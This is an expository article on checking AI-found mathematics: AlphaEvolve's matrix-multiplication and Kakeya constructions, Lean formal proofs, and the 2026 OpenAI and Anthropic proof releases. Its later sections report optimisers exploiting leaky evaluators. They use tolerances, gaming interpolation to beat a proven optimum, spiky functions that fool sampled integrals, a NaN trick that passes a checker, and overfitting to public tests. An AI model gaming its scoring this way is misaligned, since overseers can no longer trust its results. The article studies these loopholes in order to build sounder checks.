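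AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that did not use a language model, treated the search for such a sum as a game. As Chen and Jiang describe it, the system starts from T and tries to finish in as few moves as possible, where each move corresponds to one multiplication. AlphaEvolve had its language models rewrite a standard numerical optimiser, which gradually adjusts the coefficients to reduce the total error in the equations.

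### Turning an approximate answer into an exact one

A numerical optimiser rarely makes the error exactly zero, and a very small error does not show that an exact scheme exists. A similar problem with polynomials shows why. Suppose the goal is to write x²y as a combination of as few cubes as possible. For any small number ε,

((x + εy)³ − x³) / 3ε = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3.

These two cubes can approximate x²y as closely as needed. But no two cubes give it exactly, because a combination of two different cubes has three different linear factors (over the complex numbers), while x²y has x as a factor twice. Three cubes are enough, since x²y = ((x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³) / 6. The same thing happens with tensors. An optimiser that only reduces the error can therefore keep approaching an exact scheme that does not exist, while the coefficients grow like 1/ε.

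AlphaEvolve's evaluator avoided this problem by rounding the coefficients before scoring a scheme. Novikov and colleagues also asked in their prompt for programs that produce nearly whole numbers. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added a penalty for coefficients far from integers or half-integers and another for large values.

After rounding, every coefficient is a multiple of 1/2, so the product of three coefficients is a multiple of 1/8. Each of the 4,096 sums is therefore either exactly right or wrong by at least 1/8. For complex coefficients, this applies to the real and imaginary parts separately. An ordinary computer also stores such fractions exactly unless the numbers are enormous.

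The score that guided the search combined the lowest number of products that a program reached with the share of random starting points from which it reached that number. This share varies from run to run, which is harmless because the score only decides which programs the language models see next. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve on three other problems and also combined strict tests of validity with partial credit for progress. He ran about ten experiments per problem, partly to close loopholes in his scoring rules. Such a loophole can waste days of computing, but a reader can still catch a wrong scheme by checking the equations.

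AlphaEvolve lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. In the table, 3×4×7 means a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix.

| Size | Before | AlphaEvolve | Size | Before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4×5 | 33 | 32 | 3×5×6 | 70 | 68 |
| 2×4×7 | 46 | 45 | 3×5×7 | 82 | 80 |
| 2×4×8 | 52 | 51 | 4×4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 2×5×6 | 48 | 47 | 4×4×5 | 62 | 61 |
| 3×4×6 | 56 | 54 | 4×4×7 | 87 | 85 |
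| 3×4×7 | 66 | 63 | 4×4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 3×4×8 | 75 | 74 | 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 |

The 4×4×8 result follows from the 4×4×4 result. A 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side, so 48 multiplications for each half give 96, just as the earlier 98 was twice 49. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the existing records of 23 and 93. The schemes for 3×4×7, 4×4×4 and 4×4×8 used complex numbers.

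The "before" columns show the records Novikov and colleagues knew of in May 2025, and the others may have been beaten since. Alexandre Sedoglavic of the University of Lille maintains a public catalogue of the best known schemes, which is a better source for current records than any single paper.

### The first improvement in 56 years

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48 multiplications as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting". Whether that is true depends on what counts as a scheme.

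People had known how to multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications since 1968, a year before Strassen's paper. Shmuel Winograd's method uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each entry of the result is a row of A times a column of B, with four terms, so it needs two products of the bracketed kind. The 16 entries therefore need 32 products. The corrections x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ depend only on the row, so the method computes them once for each of the four rows, which takes 8 more multiplications. The columns take another 8, for a total of 48. Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970, for number systems that allow division by 2. In 2019 Rosowski found a similar method for 3×3 matrices that uses 21 multiplications, compared with 23 for the best known tensor decomposition.

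None of these methods contradicts AlphaEvolve's claim, because they all work only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding Winograd's bracket gives y₂x₂ where the answer needs x₂y₂, and these are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices. The check of Strassen's scheme above never changed the order in which an a and a b were multiplied, so his scheme remains correct when every entry is itself a matrix. A program can therefore split large matrices into blocks, apply the scheme to the blocks, and apply it again to each product of two blocks. Methods like Winograd's and Waksman's can multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, but they can't be applied to blocks in this way.

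Saving a multiplication matters most when the algorithm is applied repeatedly. On a single 4×4 product, going from 49 to 48 saves 2%. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes five levels of splitting, so the count falls from 49⁵ = 282 million to 48⁵ = 255 million, a saving of almost 10%. Over many levels, the number of multiplications for n×n matrices grows like n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. Theorists have proved much better exponents, below 2.4, but their methods are impractical for matrices of any realistic size. Fewer multiplications also do not necessarily mean less running time.

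The other apparent exception is AlphaTensor's scheme with 47 products, which can be applied repeatedly but works only over the two-element field, where 1 + 1 = 0. There, each of the 4,096 sums only has to be odd or even as required. A sum that equals 2 where it should be 0 passes, but it would make the scheme wrong for ordinary numbers. Some schemes for the two-element field can be repaired by changing signs and adding even numbers to the coefficients, but passing the check in that field does not guarantee that such a repair exists.

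AlphaEvolve's scheme has the reverse restriction. It contains halves, so it cannot be used in fields where 2 = 0, since dividing by 2 is impossible there. The later rational version by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic has the same limitation, so it does not replace AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme. AlphaTensor's scheme uses 47 products in fields where 2 = 0, and the rational scheme uses 48 in all others, so together they beat Strassen's 49 over every field.

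The 56-year claim is therefore correct in its precise form. The body of the paper by Novikov and colleagues states it as an open problem about tensor rank over fields of characteristic zero (number systems in which repeatedly adding 1 never gives 0). A shorter version, such as "the first way to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications", is false because such a method was found more than half a century earlier.

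### When a construction is the best possible

A scheme with 48 products proves that the rank is at most 48. It cannot prove that 47 products are too few, because that would require ruling out every choice of coefficients for a scheme with 47 products.

Simple lower bounds are weak. Suppose a scheme multiplies 4×4 matrices A and B using R products, and let B be the identity matrix, so the result is A. Each product then becomes a fixed linear combination of the entries of A, and the scheme recovers all 16 entries from these R combinations. Since the entries can vary independently, R must be at least 16. More sophisticated arguments raise this bound, but it remains well below 48.

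A construction settles the question only when it matches a proven upper bound, as the 50-point graph with 175 edges does. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) found three new cases with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Their problem is to fill a rectangular grid with zeros and as many ones as possible, so that no three rows and three columns meet in nine ones. A grid with 11 rows and 21 columns has 165 × 1,330 = 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns, and a program can check them all almost instantly.

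The search found a valid grid of this size with 116 ones. Earlier work had proved that 116 was an upper bound, so the maximum is exactly 116. The search also matched known upper bounds with 121 ones in an 11×22 grid and 132 in a 12×22 grid. Optimality is therefore exactly checkable too in these three cases, but it depends on upper bounds that mathematicians proved independently of the search. Each grid size cost less than $30 to search.

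For another 41 grid sizes, the search found valid grids that fall short of the known upper bounds, sometimes by only one. Bhan and colleagues point out that many of these grids may already be optimal and the upper bounds too high. Their tests on seven grid sizes with known maximums are a reason for caution, because the search reached the maximum in four and returned valid but suboptimal grids in the other three.

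## Formal proof: from tested cases to claims about all cases

Checking a list of 512 points proves something only about those points. Mathematicians usually want a construction that works at every size, but an evaluator can test only finitely many sizes, so the rest require a proof. A computer can check that proof too if someone writes it in a formal language.

### Eight successes and three failures

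Erdős problem 506, from a long list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, asks how few circles n points in the plane can determine. A circle counts if it passes through at least three of the points, and the points must not all lie on one line or one circle. A natural arrangement has n − 1 points on a circle and one outside, placed so that as many pairs as possible on the circle line up with the outside point. Every other pair forms a new circle with it. Including the original circle, the total is

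F(n) = 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 − ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Wang (2026), in *Circles Determined by Planar Point Sets Erdős Problem 506*, shows that F(n) is the minimum for every n from 4 upwards except 6, 7 and 8. There, 8, 11 and 17 circles are enough, although the formula gives 9, 13 and 19. Somebody who tested 4, 5 and every n from 9 to 14 would see eight successes and no failures, and the general claim would still be false.

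Exceptions can also lie far beyond the tested cases. The number of primes up to x is smaller than an approximation called the logarithmic integral at every x where anyone has computed both. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often.

Wang's result combines a general argument for n ≥ 15 with exact computer searches for smaller n. An AI system called Eureka began with numerical checks for n ≥ 16, people then found a proof for n ≥ 92, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped lower the threshold to 15. Wang has translated "the mathematical part of the argument" into a formal language, so a reader also has to check the searches.

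Ordinary published proofs can also be wrong. A 1967 theorem gave (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 as a lower bound on the minimum for every n above 393. The arrangement described above has about n/2 fewer circles than that bound, so the theorem was false for every n it covered. Later authors corrected it.

### Kakeya sets: a pattern, a formula and a proof

Georgiev and colleagues went from tested cases to a formal proof on a problem about Kakeya sets. The setting resembles that of cap sets, but arithmetic wraps around at a prime p instead of at 3. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. The whole space is a Kakeya set, and the problem is to find a much smaller one.

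For any one prime p, a program can check a proposed set exactly by looking for a line in each direction, of which there are p² + p + 1 in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for every prime in some infinite class, so the evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the resulting sets, scaled to make them comparable.

One of its three-dimensional constructions is for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The set consists of

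- all points (x, (q₁ + q₂)/2 − x² − g, (q₁ − q₂)/2), with q₁ and q₂ in S;
- all points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is in S;
- all points (0, y, 0).

School algebra shows that this is a Kakeya set. Take the direction (1, a, b) and look for a line of points (x, c + ax, e + bx). Such a point belongs to the first piece if both

x² + (a + b)x + (c + e + g) and x² + (a − b)x + (c − e + g)

are squares. Choose c and e so that the constant terms are (a + b)²/4 and (a − b)²/4. The two expressions are then (x + (a + b)/2)² and (x + (a − b)/2)², which are squares for every x, so the whole line is in the set. For the direction (0, a, 1), the points (0, a²/4 + az, z) are in the second piece, because y + z² = (z + a/2)². The third piece is itself a line in the only direction left, (0, 1, 0). The argument treats p as an unknown, so these few lines cover infinitely many primes.

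The size takes more work. The slices with x ≠ 0 contain (p − 1)(p + 1)²/4 points in total. In the slice x = 0, the second and third pieces together have (p² + 2p − 1)/2 points, and the first piece adds another (p − 1)(p − 5)/8. The sum is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

The hard part is counting the overlap in the slice x = 0. If q₁ = a² and q₂ = b², a point of the first piece lies outside the second exactly when ((a + b)² + 1)((a − b)² + 1) is not a square modulo p. The count depends on how often m² + 1 is a square, which depends on the remainder of p. The improvement is small because the best earlier construction had the same first two terms and an unspecified error proportional to p.

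Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's promising programs to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived size formulas and proofs. They then compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes and took a match as some reason to trust the proof. The formula above gives 53 of 125 points for p = 5 and 697 of 2,197 for p = 13, and a mistaken derivation would be unlikely to reproduce many such numbers.

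If somebody had proved that the size was a cubic polynomial in p, its values at four primes would determine the formula, since two different cubics agree at no more than three values of p. But the evaluator's scores cannot prove that the size is a polynomial.

To be certain that one of Deep Think's arguments was correct, researchers had AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, translate it into the language of the proof assistant Lean. This was possible because the argument was elementary, though long, and because Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, already contained everything it needed.

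In higher dimensions this last step was out of reach:

| Dimension | Size of the set, for primes with remainder 1 | How Georgiev and colleagues checked the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 | Compared the formula with computed sizes; formal Lean proof in one instance |
| 4 | p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^1.5) | By hand |
| 5 | p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256 + O(p^2.5) | By hand |

Deep Think's four-dimensional proof involves elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. The number of solutions modulo p varies irregularly from prime to prime, so the formula for the size, unlike the exact three-dimensional one, has an error term. The error is O(p^1.5), meaning at most some fixed multiple of p^1.5. Since the multiple can be anything, no finite list of computed sizes can contradict the formula. Comparing it with data therefore did not help, and AlphaProof could not handle the proof,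 so people had to read the argument themselves instead of relying on these two machine checks.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts a proof only if fixed rules of inference lead from the stated axioms to the stated theorem. Other software, including a language model, can propose the steps, but only the kernel checks whether they are valid. A formal proof is therefore a certificate that the kernel checks. The proof can cover infinitely many cases in a finite file because its steps contain variables, like the p in the Kakeya argument.

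The proof does not have to be readable. On the Lean community's chat forum, Kim Morrison noticed that many steps in AlphaProof's Kakeya proof looked redundant, and Eric Wieser replied that the proof was meant to ensure the argument was correct, not to explain it to people.

A reader still has to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another rounds down, so 1/4 equals 0 unless the author specifies fractions. If someone forgets to do so when stating that every three-dimensional Kakeya set has at least (1/4)p³ points, the formal theorem says only that every such set has at least 0 points. The kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof, because that statement is trivially true. Leaving out a condition can cause a similar problem. Erdős problem 506 requires that the points not all lie on one circle. Without that condition,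 they could determine just one circle, and the lower bound that took decades to prove would be false.

A different kind of mismatch affected OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed in October that the two do not correspond. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem can still be correct, but the Lean check does not support the argument in the paper.

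Checking a statement is much less work than understanding a proof. In November 2026, a committee of five physicists examined OpenAI's claim that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they confirmed that the statement in about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, but they could still vouch for the result as long as the definitions used in the statement were also right. Their reading also showed that the theorem covers only the first half of the prize problem.

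The axioms need checking too. Lean lets an author fill a gap with the word "sorry" or declare any convenient statement an axiom. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes, so a reader can easily find such shortcuts. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. The native_decide option speeds up large calculations by running compiled code, but then the reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

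Finally, the kernel could have a bug. This risk came up on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the AI model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day, and that it could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. Using several checkers does protect against a bug in any one of them, but they would all accept a misstated theorem, because they all check the proof against the same formal statement. The Riemann hypothesis is at least short enough for many people to compare the formal version with the textbook one.

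### 722 manuscripts, some with formal proofs

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page package with a Lean proof for every result. On 6 October OpenAI published a less thoroughly checked collection of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced all of them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems.

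About 42% of the main results have a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That is roughly 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI warned that some of those without a formal proof could contain errors. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

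Errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's later *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, a share that could rise because nobody can referee 722 manuscripts in a day.

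Mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The number of failures matters only for the results that were not formally proved, because a model that attempts thousands of problems will produce some wrong proofs that look right, and these are the most likely to survive an informal review.

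Outside confirmation has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable, but only one of those had a Lean proof. Some of the writing makes the results harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

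A formal proof can make a result credible before anyone understands it. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that he was "pretty sure" the proof was correct because it had a Lean certificate, although humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, could not read the paper without an AI's help.

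Several of the claims Aaronson lists are about algorithms. One manuscript gives a method for multiplying n×n matrices in time proportional to at most n^2.25, compared with the n^2.792 that follows from AlphaEvolve's 48 products. Another gives a method for multiplying integers in slightly less than n log n time, which Aaronson puts at roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Even for numbers with 2⁶⁴ digits, and with equal constants, the saving would be less than one part in a trillion. No benchmark could detect a saving that small, so the claim depends entirely on its proof, and the proof gives no reason to expect a faster program.

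Number theorists have made the most progress with a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed. The manuscript claims that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the relevant zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". If correctly stated and checked, Alpöge's theorem now implies the same result by a separate route, and the theorem would remain true even if the October manuscript contained a mistake.

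## How evaluators that look exact can accept wrong constructions

Cap sets and matrix-multiplication schemes consist of whole numbers or simple fractions, so a short program can check them without rounding. Many other constructions involve distances, areas or functions on a continuous range, and their evaluators have to approximate. Some of the loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit came from such approximations. An evaluator can accept a wrong construction because it tolerates small errors, tests a continuous condition at only finitely many points, has a bug, or tests something other than the stated condition.

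### What a tolerance is worth

Suppose two circles have radii 0.1 and 0.2 and their centres are 0.3 apart, so they just touch. In the 16-digit arithmetic that most programs use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. A checker that rejects any two circles whose radii sum to more than the distance between their centres will reject this valid pair. Programmers therefore add a tolerance, the amount by which a candidate may violate a constraint before the checker rejects it.

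The tolerance is usually much larger than the rounding error, and an optimiser can use all of it. Take the problem of packing 26 circles of any sizes into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Let the tolerance be ε = 10⁻⁶, both for overlaps and for circles that stick out of the square. Starting from any valid packing, an optimiser can enlarge the whole picture about its centre by a factor of 1 + ε and then add ε/2 to every radius. No two circles now overlap by more than ε, and none sticks out by more than ε, so the checker accepts the result. If the original radii added up to S, the new ones add up to

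(1 + ε)S + 13ε.

This is also the most the tolerance can add. Subtracting ε/2 from every radius of an accepted packing with sum R, then shrinking the packing by a factor of 1 + ε, makes it valid, so the best valid sum is at least (R − 13ε)/(1 + ε). Since the best known sums are about 2.6, the tolerance can add at most about 15.6ε, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. A cruder repair subtracts ε from every radius and lowers the sum by 26ε, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

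A reader who knows only the score and the tolerance should subtract the smaller amount before comparing the score with a record. If the coordinates are public, the reader can do better by keeping the centres and recalculating the radii. With fixed centres, every constraint is linear in the radii, so linear programming finds the best valid radii. Most distances between centres are irrational, but rounding each one down to a fraction keeps the result valid.

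The 2025 circle-packing records show why an evaluator's tolerance matters. The earlier records had only three decimal places. According to Georgiev and colleagues, DeepMind first published a simplified construction with truncated values, which was enough to improve the third decimal. Other groups then refined later decimals, and a short AlphaEvolve run overtook them again. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could not explain a gain of 0.001, which is about 64 times the gain it allows, but it could explain all of a gain in the sixth decimal.

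*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports that its open-source system beat AlphaEvolve's reported sums of radii for 26 and 32 circles, and claims a new record for 32. Because DeepMind truncated its first published values, another system could beat them just by recovering the missing digits. Anyone claiming a record should therefore compare the new packing with the full-precision construction that DeepMind has since released, and check both with the same tolerance, preferably zero.

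Optimisers adapt to tolerances. One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to stack blocks so that the top one hangs as far as possible over the edge of a table. The evaluator required the stack to be stable by more than a small margin. AlphaEvolve's final program used the textbook solution and moved every block back by exactly twice that margin. This was harmless and slightly reduced the overhang. If an evaluator allows small violations instead of requiring a margin, the same kind of adjustment raises the score.

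### Equations that almost hold

Shrinking the circles repairs a packing because its constraints are inequalities. When the constraints are equations, as they are for matrix-multiplication schemes, a very small error does not show that an exact solution exists.

A numerical test for spherical designs can accept a set that isn't one. A spherical design is a finite set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to some degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set when its total error was below 10⁻⁸. That total is a sum of squares, so one of the underlying sums can still be wrong by almost 10⁻⁴. On the ordinary sphere, AlphaEvolve found sets that passed this test with 198 points for degree 19 and 234 points for degree 21, fewer than in the published designs.

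Georgiev and colleagues say that these sets are only candidates and leave certification to future work. They suggest proving by computer that an exact design lies close to the approximate one. For example, 1.4² is less than 2 and 1.5² is greater, so x² = 2 has an exact solution between 1.4 and 1.5, even though no finite decimal equals it. Similar theorems exist for systems of many equations, but they require guaranteed bounds on how fast each equation changes near the candidate.

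The same paper tests whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other. AlphaEvolve reduced the sum of squared errors to about 10⁻²³. Other mathematicians had already proved that seven such cylinders exist, so this result is trustworthy. With eight cylinders the error never fell below 0.003, which suggests that eight are impossible but does not prove it. The evaluator also required all contacts to lie inside a cube with side length 100. Without that limit, AlphaEvolve could have used nearly parallel cylinders, for which the usual distance formula divides one tiny number by another and magnifies rounding errors.

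### Conditions tested at finitely many points

The polynomial P(x) = (x − 0.505)² − 10⁻⁶ is positive at each of the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, but negative at 0.505. An evaluator that tests only those points would accept the false claim that P is never negative between 0 and 1. Georgiev and colleagues give this kind of discretised positivity test as an example of a leaky evaluator.

Their clearest case is the problem of finding the lowest possible triangle density in a graph (the fraction of triples of vertices that form triangles) for each edge density (the fraction of pairs of vertices joined by an edge). AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graph-like objects, each of which gives one point on a chart of edge density against triangle density. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area under them, and the scores soon beat the proven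 optimum.

The mistake was to join the points with straight lines, because the true minimum curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards. At edge densities 1/2 and 2/3, the minimum triangle densities are 0 and 2/9, so a straight line gives 0.111 halfway between them, where the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had learned to place its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible.

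The repair used a bound on how fast triangle density can rise with edge density. In a graph with n vertices, each new edge creates fewer than n triangles. Raising the edge density by δ adds about δn²/2 edges and so at most about δn³/2 triangles. There are about n³/6 possible triangles, so the triangle density rises by at most 3δ. The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve must lie below all these lines, so a score could no longer beat the optimum. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

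In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically from samples. The system always ended up with highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores. For instance, the evaluator misses the area of a narrow spike between two sample points.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. They did not rerun the problem, but this restriction would eliminate the error. The quantity to minimise compares a function with a shifted copy of itself. For a step function, this quantity is linear in the shift between consecutive multiples of the step width. Its minimum therefore occurs at one of finitely many multiples, so a program can compute it exactly.

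A bound on how fast a function changes can also make sampling reliable. AlphaEvolve searched for polynomials with coefficients 1 and −1 whose absolute value stays as low as possible on the unit circle. The evaluator took the largest value at evenly spaced points, which can miss a peak. Georgiev and colleagues rechecked their results on finer grids, but a theorem of Bernstein would give a guarantee. If a polynomial of degree n has maximum M on the circle, its value there changes at a rate of at most nM. With K sample points, every point is within π/K of a sample. If m is the largest sampled value, then

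M ≤ m + πnM/K, so M ≤ m/(1 − πn/K).

For degree 100 and 10,000 sample points, the true maximum is therefore at most 3.3% above the sampled one.

Sampling can miss a counterexample to a universal claim, but it cannot create a false one, apart from rounding error, because a single failing point disproves the claim. Schmeisser's conjecture is that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie in the unit disc, then every point in the smallest convex region containing those zeros is within distance 1 of a point where the derivative is zero. When AlphaEvolve looked for a counterexample, the evaluator tested only some points of the region. Any tested point more than distance 1 from every zero of the derivative would have disproved the conjecture.

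A score estimated by random sampling is a measurement, even if it looks exact. In a three-dimensional version of the Kakeya needle problem, AlphaEvolve arranged thin slanted prisms to overlap as much as possible, and the evaluator estimated their combined volume from random points. Suppose the prisms fill a tenth of a box and the evaluator tests a million points. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/10⁶) = 0.0003 of the box's volume, or 0.3% of the prisms' combined volume. If the evaluator uses fresh random points each time, the lowest estimate among 1,000 equally good arrangements would be about 1% too small.

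### Bugs and mismatched conditions

A checker can accept an invalid construction because of how its comparisons are written. When a calculation has no meaningful result, such as infinity minus infinity, standard floating-point arithmetic returns NaN, "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is smaller or larger than another value is false. Suppose a circle-packing checker rejects a packing if the distance between any two centres is smaller than the sum of their radii, or if any circle extends past a wall. If the optimiser submits 26 circles of radius 1,000 with NaN as their coordinates, all of these tests are false and the checker accepts the packing, with radii that sum to 26,000. The programmer can prevent this by making the checker accept a packing only if every distance is at least the sum of the two radii and every circle is inside the walls.

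Other evaluators work as written but test the wrong condition. Search programs often subtract a penalty for each violation, because partial credit helps the optimiser improve. The penalty has to outweigh any gain from the violation. In one packing problem, Georgiev and colleagues minimised the size of the container plus the overlapping area, and say they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement contains overlaps. This is hard to guarantee with an area penalty. If a corner moves a distance δ into a neighbouring shape, the container might shrink by an amount proportional to δ, while the overlap is proportional to δ², so for small δ the gain would be larger than the penalty. A separate final test for overlaps avoids the problem.

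A penalty in another of their problems does guarantee validity. The task was to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N without any forbidden pairs. The score was the fraction of numbers chosen minus the number of forbidden pairs. The fraction is at most 1 and each forbidden pair lowers the score by 1, so only a valid set can have a positive score.

Sometimes an exact check covers less than the claim it is used to support. AlphaEvolve searched for sets of N numbers, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, that produce few different sums and products. The best constructions known for large primes produce about N^1.5 of them. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets produced slightly fewer, and the counts were correct. But Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the small sizes and would become negligible as N grew, so the sets did not improve the known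 growth rate.

Programming contests have a similar gap between the public tests that contestants see and the private tests that determine their scores. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, rescored programs from four optimisers on the contests' private tests. Two of the optimisers had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

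### More digits, intervals and exact arithmetic

The simplest stronger check is to repeat the calculation with more digits. *An Improved Lower Bound for Packing 203 Equal Spheres* (Peng, 2026) used an ordinary numerical search to raise the best known radius for 203 equal spheres in a unit cube from 0.088145402159 to 0.088145634693. The gain is only 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, so an error within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could be larger than the gain itself. Peng wrote a separate program that checked all 20,503 pairs of spheres and all 1,218 wall constraints in 100-digit arithmetic, and it found no violations.

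Peng calls this "only a high-precision numerical verification rather than an interval-arithmetic proof". The program does not calculate a guaranteed limit on its rounding errors, though an error in roughly the hundredth digit is very unlikely to matter for a gain in the seventh.

Calculating with more digits can expose a false result. *NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) describes a neural-network search that kept producing apparent improvements from equations with condition numbers of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. The condition number limits how much a calculation can magnify relative errors in its input. With 16-digit arithmetic, a magnification of 10¹⁷ can leave no correct digits. Roeling had to reject these candidates after recalculating them with more digits.

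Interval arithmetic provides the missing guarantee by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounding outwards at every step. Suppose the centres of two circles are 0.1 apart both horizontally and vertically. The distance between them, 0.1 × √2, lies between 0.14142 and 0.14143. The program can then prove that the circles don't overlap if their radii add up to 0.1414, and that they do if the radii add up to 0.1415. For a sum of 0.141425, it needs more digits. If the circles touch exactly, no number of digits is enough, so the author has to shrink them slightly.

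Exact arithmetic can also handle circles that touch. Squaring both sides of the comparison removes the square root, so the program can compare 0.141425² = 0.020001030625 with 0.02 and conclude that the circles overlap. The same method would turn Peng's check into a proof. The saved coordinates and the claimed radius are finite decimals, so multiplying them by a large enough power of ten makes them whole numbers. A program would then need only 21,721 exact comparisons.

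AlphaEvolve's kissing configuration needs this kind of check. The kissing number is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Shrinking spheres cannot repair an overlap here, because all the spheres must have the same size. In three dimensions the kissing number is 12, but an evaluator that let the centres of unit spheres be 0.09 too close would accept 13 spheres.

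Georgiev and colleagues minimised the total overlap and then used simple mathematical results to turn the approximate configuration into an exact one. One way to do this is to multiply the 593 direction vectors by a large number and round their coordinates to whole numbers. For every pair of vectors x and y, a program then checks that

|x − y|² ≥ |x|² and |x − y|² ≥ |y|².

If both inequalities hold, the side from x to y is at least as long as either other side of the triangle formed by x, y and the origin, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°. Unit spheres centred in these directions at distance 2 from the origin then have centres at least 2 apart, so they do not overlap. There are 175,528 pairs, and each inequality compares two whole numbers. Rounding changes the vectors slightly, but this doesn't matter because the program checks the rounded ones. Georgiev and colleagues' table from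 November 2025 lists 593 as the best lower bound and 868 as the best upper bound.

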